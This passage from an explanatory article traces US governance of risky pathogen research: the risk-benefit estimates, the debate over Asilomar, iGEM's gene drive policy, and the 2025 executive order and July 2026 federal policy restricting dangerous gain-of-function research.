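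Lipsitch's higher estimate of the risk implies between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. By a rough calculation, at a deliberately low $1 million per life, each laboratory would owe between $2 billion and $1.4 trillion a year. Even the lowest of these charges would amount to a ban for almost any laboratory. On Fouchier's estimate, the charge would be close to nothing. Pricing the risk would make this disagreement visible and leave a specialist to settle it, but the result would depend largely on which specialist was chosen.

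Better data would narrow the range, but there is little of it. Snyder and colleagues cite a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory infections in which the immediate cause could not be determined in 80 percent of cases. The international standard for managing these risks gives little guidance on how to quantify them or how well different precautions work, according to *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026).

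Benefits are even harder to quantify. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later said that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic, but no one could have sensibly quantified that in advance. Numbers can help in comparing two laboratories or two kinds of protective equipment, but at present they are not enough to determine whether the most dangerous experiments should take place.

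### Work that moves elsewhere

A common objection to central control is that risky work will move to private laboratories or to other countries. Under the present system, a quarter of private US research on human pathogens, or roughly 6 percent of all such research in the country, already receives no federal oversight, according to an estimate cited by Snyder and colleagues. They write that no federal authority could prevent a privately funded researcher from trying to make the MERS virus more transmissible. A law that applied to everyone would close this loophole.

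To enforce a law, regulators would also have to find the laboratories. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, followed up a complaint about parked cars and discovered an illegal facility with nearly a thousand mice and samples of some twenty infectious agents. The CDC concluded from the labels that none was a select agent, and decided that it had no authority to help test the samples or clean up the site. The case shows how little the government knew about laboratories outside its programs, though it is not an example of scientists fleeing regulation, because the business mainly shipped fraudulent test kits and was probably not doing research at the time.

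The evidence on work moving abroad is mixed. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (2025), Gillum reports that some researchers were already moving projects abroad after a presidential order that year restricted "dangerous" gain-of-function research, though he gives no figures. He objects that the order left its key terms undefined, but he still wants a central agency. Clear rules might drive away fewer researchers than vague ones.

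Snyder and colleagues compare the United States with countries whose rules are stricter and more unified. In 2020 Switzerland produced 2,623 biomedical and health papers per million people, Canada 1,263 and the United Kingdom 1,234, against 874 in the United States. These figures cover all of biomedicine, most of which involves no dangerous pathogens, so the departure of a few virologists would not be visible in them. But they make it unlikely that unified regulation severely damages a country's biological research. Farquhar and colleagues add that many scientists want to stay at leading laboratories even if the rules are looser elsewhere. Wolinetz warns that this attraction also gives the United States influence over safety abroad, because foreign scientists want its money and training, and that it would lose this influence if its own research declined.

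### The argument over Asilomar

How much to trust scientists with these decisions depends partly on what happened at Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall, in their 2025 essay, treat the conference as a success of responsible science. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut sees it as a harmful precedent. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that the conference's real legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He writes that this may win "public acquiescence" and protect scientists' freedom for a time, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

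Palmer warned of a "culture of invincibility", worried that scientists who police themselves would grow careless. Hurlbut's objection concerns the public's place in the decision, so it would apply even if those scientists never had an accident. Surveys offer only weak evidence that Asilomar's model caused public distrust. They show that American trust in science has fallen since 2020 and that most of the public believes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the decline in trust came 45 years after the conference and during a pandemic.

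Wolinetz doubts that the 1970s were a case of pure self-regulation. Scientists faced strong pressure to create a system of oversight or see the technology prohibited, and the NIH committee that managed the guidelines gave the public a forum for debating them. If Wolinetz is right, Asilomar is poor support for relying on voluntary restraint today, because scientists in the 1970s were acting under a credible threat of prohibition.

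The newer proposals give the public a larger but still limited role. Gillum and colleagues want public consultations and open forums while their proposed agency writes its rules. Farquhar and colleagues would let elected legislatures, or a body answerable to voters, decide how much weight to give the harm from an accident. In both plans, specialists would still decide whether a particular experiment went ahead.

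## How the article was received and what US policy did next

### Press coverage and citations

Most of the press coverage consisted of one story, Fyffe's (2015) *New approach needed for governance of risky research, scholars say*, which Stanford's news service published on 17 December 2015. The science news site Medical Xpress ran it the next day, and the trade magazine Lab Manager also reprinted it. The story quotes only Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman, so its readers heard from no one who disagreed with them. No published reply to the *Science* article has turned up.

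Scholars occasionally cited the article. *Concepts to Bolster Biorisk Management*, which draws 19 ideas from conversations with specialists in biosafety and biosecurity, cites it on weak enforcement, poor measures of performance, and the lack of central guidance and oversight. Farquhar and colleagues cited it when discussing private research, and Evans and colleagues when discussing the shortage of data. All three papers cite the article's account of what was wrong rather than its proposal to appoint a White House official. The most detailed plan for a new agency, by Gillum and colleagues in 2024, does not cite it. Later policy resembles the 2015 proposals in several respects, but there is no good evidence that the article was the cause.

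### How iGEM learned to regulate gene drives

The article had asked for oversight that did more than react to events. Palmer later co-wrote *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022), which documents an attempt at this. It describes how the organizers of iGEM, the student genetic engineering competition, came to regulate gene drives. The competition's safety committee had discussed the subject and assumed it had several years to write a policy, but the first student project came 11 months after a key paper demonstrated the technique in yeast.

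In 2016 a University of Minnesota team in the iGEM competition tried to build a gene drive in yeast and a "recovery drive" to reverse it. The organizers did not realize this until the students arrived to present their finished work. The team had filled in a safety form, but the certified professional who reviewed it did not flag the project. The university's biosafety office had no reporting rule for gene drives and did not know about this one. The drive never worked, and leading researchers in the field did not consider the project dangerous, but iGEM counts it as a near miss.

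The reviewers were qualified to spot familiar hazards, but this one was too new for them to recognize, even though nobody had been hiding anything. Millett and colleagues conclude that review by individual technical experts is limited and should be combined with other methods. Palmer made a similar complaint in 2015 about relying on a narrow set of experts.

The committee drafted a policy at that year's event and released it in February 2017. Teams need special permission to work on gene drives, and to get it they must discuss their plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. The organizers defined a gene drive by what it does, so that new techniques would not make the rule obsolete. This caused some confusion, and over the next two years six teams declared gene drive projects that turned out not to be gene drives. The organizers added exclusions in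 2019, and no team has declared one since. While writing the case study, the authors noticed that readers might mistake the clarified wording for a complete list, so they changed it again.

The rule clearly improved, but it has not been seriously tested. No team has proposed a real gene drive since 2016, so the committee has ruled only on false alarms. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that the extra paperwork may have discouraged students from proposing one.

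### The 2017 framework and the 2022 article

The federal government ended its funding pause in December 2017, after setting up a review for experiments expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, ran the review. This moved the decision one level above the agency that awarded the grants, which partly addressed Fukuyama's objection about conflicting interests.

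Five years later Palmer and Relman returned to the subject in *Science* with four co-authors: Jassi Pannu, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Marc Lipsitch. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (2022) appeared while the government was reconsidering its rules. CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* lists its main recommendations:

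- DURC rules should apply to all human pathogens, not only to 15 listed agents.
- Reviews should do more to evaluate accidents, theft and diversion by insiders.
- An independent, government-led assessment of risks and benefits should determine whether a project goes ahead, and under what conditions.
- The government should bring in outside experts. The HHS review used only government experts and did not disclose who they were.
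- Every federal agency that funds work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens should submit it to the same review.

The list suggests that little had changed. The 15 agents dated from the first DURC policy, in 2012, and the "narrow set of technical experts" was still narrow and now also anonymous. But in 2015 Palmer and Relman mainly wanted someone to take charge. By 2022 there was a review process to criticize, and their recommendations were about what it should cover and who should take part. The abstract still calls for effective institutions and leadership, but CISAC's list does not include a special assistant to the president.

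### A policy that never started

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) combined the rules for DURC and for enhanced pathogens into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), two days after the order the NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, and no other agency had issued guidance by 9 May. Universities had spent the year preparing for rules that no longer applied, and they had little information about the new ones.

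In June, NIH (2025) told its grantees that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" or in places without adequate oversight. It suspended support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also asked OSTP for a strategy to govern research done without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The replacement policy was due within 120 days, but OSTP approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

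### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

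- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or trade losses in an important farm product. A separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and have such consequences. The government may fund it after the following review:

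1. The lead researcher judges whether the project fits either definition and attests to the answer in writing. The institution certifies the application.
2. If the project might fit, the researcher and a campus review body of at least five people complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
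4. A single independent review board for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The funding agency decides.

The new rules reach much further than those of 2015. Under the 2015 rules, probably nobody outside the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center would have had to review the cancer-causing mouse virus that Relman criticized. Under the new rules, the researchers would have to decide whether they were making the virus more harmful and whether the consequences could be large, even though the virus was on no list. If they answered no, they would have to say so in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of such denials each year.

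The definitions leave a lot to judgment. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant scientists, but does not define "substantial risk", so the line between reviewable and banned work is unclear. The policy also appears to contradict itself, since the main table allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, while the definitions state that a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow that research. Agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

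A researcher or institution that breaks the rules, or falsely denies that a project is covered, can lose current funding and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Researchers who find that their work may now fall into the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The rules do not ban purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. They apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. OSTP will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the government chose monitoring over a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

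### Whether the policy is in force

The policy formally replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies when the government issued it, but much of the new system required later steps. Counting from 20 July, funding agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board and until 17 November to publish guidance, although another passage allows 180 days for guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their review bodies. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November.

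Neither the agencies' guidance nor an announcement of a working board could be found, though either may exist. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects it has paused will stay paused until the guidance is out and the review system is in place. Cobb (2026) told biologists the same in August, in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Until both steps are complete, the practical result is close to a second funding pause, broader than the first.

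### Arguments over the ban

Bhattacharya (2026), the director of the NIH, calls the policy a "paradigm shift" in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. He argues that some research is too risky to pursue at all, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should answer for their judgments. ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and expects a public-facing review board to restore trust (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

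A single standard is a real gain for universities that had to follow several, but this one does not seem clear. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls and had by now moved to Stanford, thought the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall was harsher and thought the policy aimed to "put a chill" on infectious disease research of all kinds. That could happen. For instance, scientists often adapt human viruses to infect mice, which changes the viruses' host range. Most of that work could not cause a social catastrophe, but a cautious university might still send it for review or discourage it, because it could lose federal life science funding for up to five years if it answered wrongly. The six mistaken declarations at iGEM were made under a much narrower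 definition and with far less at stake.

The American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban itself. It warned that the broad categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The policy does exempt essential medical products and countermeasures against bioterrorism, and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the medical benefits of research. But in Stacey Schultz-Cherry's Cambodian example, the gain-of-function findings that helped flu experts decide to start on a vaccine came from experiments done years earlier by other people. A reviewer might not have recognized those experiments as work on a medical product.

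In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The HHS committee had received only four projects by 2024, and outsiders could not tell why. A board with power to audit denials could find out, which is a good answer to Doran's first question, but her second is still open.

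### The 2015 proposals and the 2026 rules

Under the 2026 policy, the Executive Office of the President leads a coordination group and must clear every agency's implementation plan, which gives the White House more control than it had in 2015. But the White House divides the work, and no single official is responsible for all of it. Agencies report each year to the head of OSTP, the national security adviser and the budget director. The events of May 2025 also exposed a weakness in the original idea, because oversight that depended on the president allowed the White House to cancel a policy on the eve of its launch and leave researchers waiting for more than a year.

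The review board comes closer to the supporting committee that the three authors wanted. Its members must cover ethics, law enforcement, security and public health as well as microbiology, and must have no conflicts of interest. The U.S. Government also requires the board to provide its members' names, which addresses one of the 2022 complaints, although the policy does not guarantee places for people from outside government. The board is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up, the researcher and the university write the assessment it relies on, and it can only make recommendations. It is unclear from the policy whether an agency could fund a project against the board's advice.

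The government has strengthened its old sanction, the loss of funding, and added legal liability. Recipients must confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, a test taken from the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could expose them to a fraud claim as well as the loss of a grant. These sanctions still fall mainly on those who take federal money. Universities with federal life science funding must now report privately funded work that may fit the definitions, which closes part of the gap that worried Relman. Companies without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and an interagency group will consider further steps. According to the policy, stopping such work everywhere would take an act of Congress. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Risky Research Review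 Act, would create a security board to review research, but it too concerns proposals for federal funding.

The rules on information sharing have improved. The board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, and OSTP can audit agencies' records. There is still no shared system for reporting laboratory accidents, though Palmer had found that kind of information lacking. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* had recommended such a system in 2025, along with standard training materials and money to help institutions keep experienced safety staff. The policy requires annual training but leaves universities to develop it.

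Fukuyama had asked for cooperative international mechanisms to prevent an arms race in risky research, but the new policy relies mostly on restrictions. It bans federal funding for life science research in countries of concern, and allows other foreign work that might pose a threat only if the institution can meet US standards. It also "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, but offers other governments nothing in return. Ending a foreign laboratory's funding keeps American money out of its experiments, but also removes the main way the United States could inspect them.

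The proposal for centers to study oversight has had the least visible effect. The National Science and Technology Council's *Evidence-Based Laboratory Biorisk Management Science & Technology Roadmap* (2022) brought research on what works in laboratory safety into federal planning. Palmer and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere collected current practices in *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023). Both are useful beginnings, but the 2026 policy provides no money for such research, even though it imposes rules whose effects nobody has measured.

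In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference. The draft would cover all biological hazards, whether or not a project involves genetic engineering, and would remove paperwork for low-risk research. It would also keep campus biosafety committees and strengthen their role, so scientists would still do much of the first review of their colleagues' work, as they have since the 1970s. The NIH held six regional listening sessions before releasing the proposal and took public comments until 19 October.
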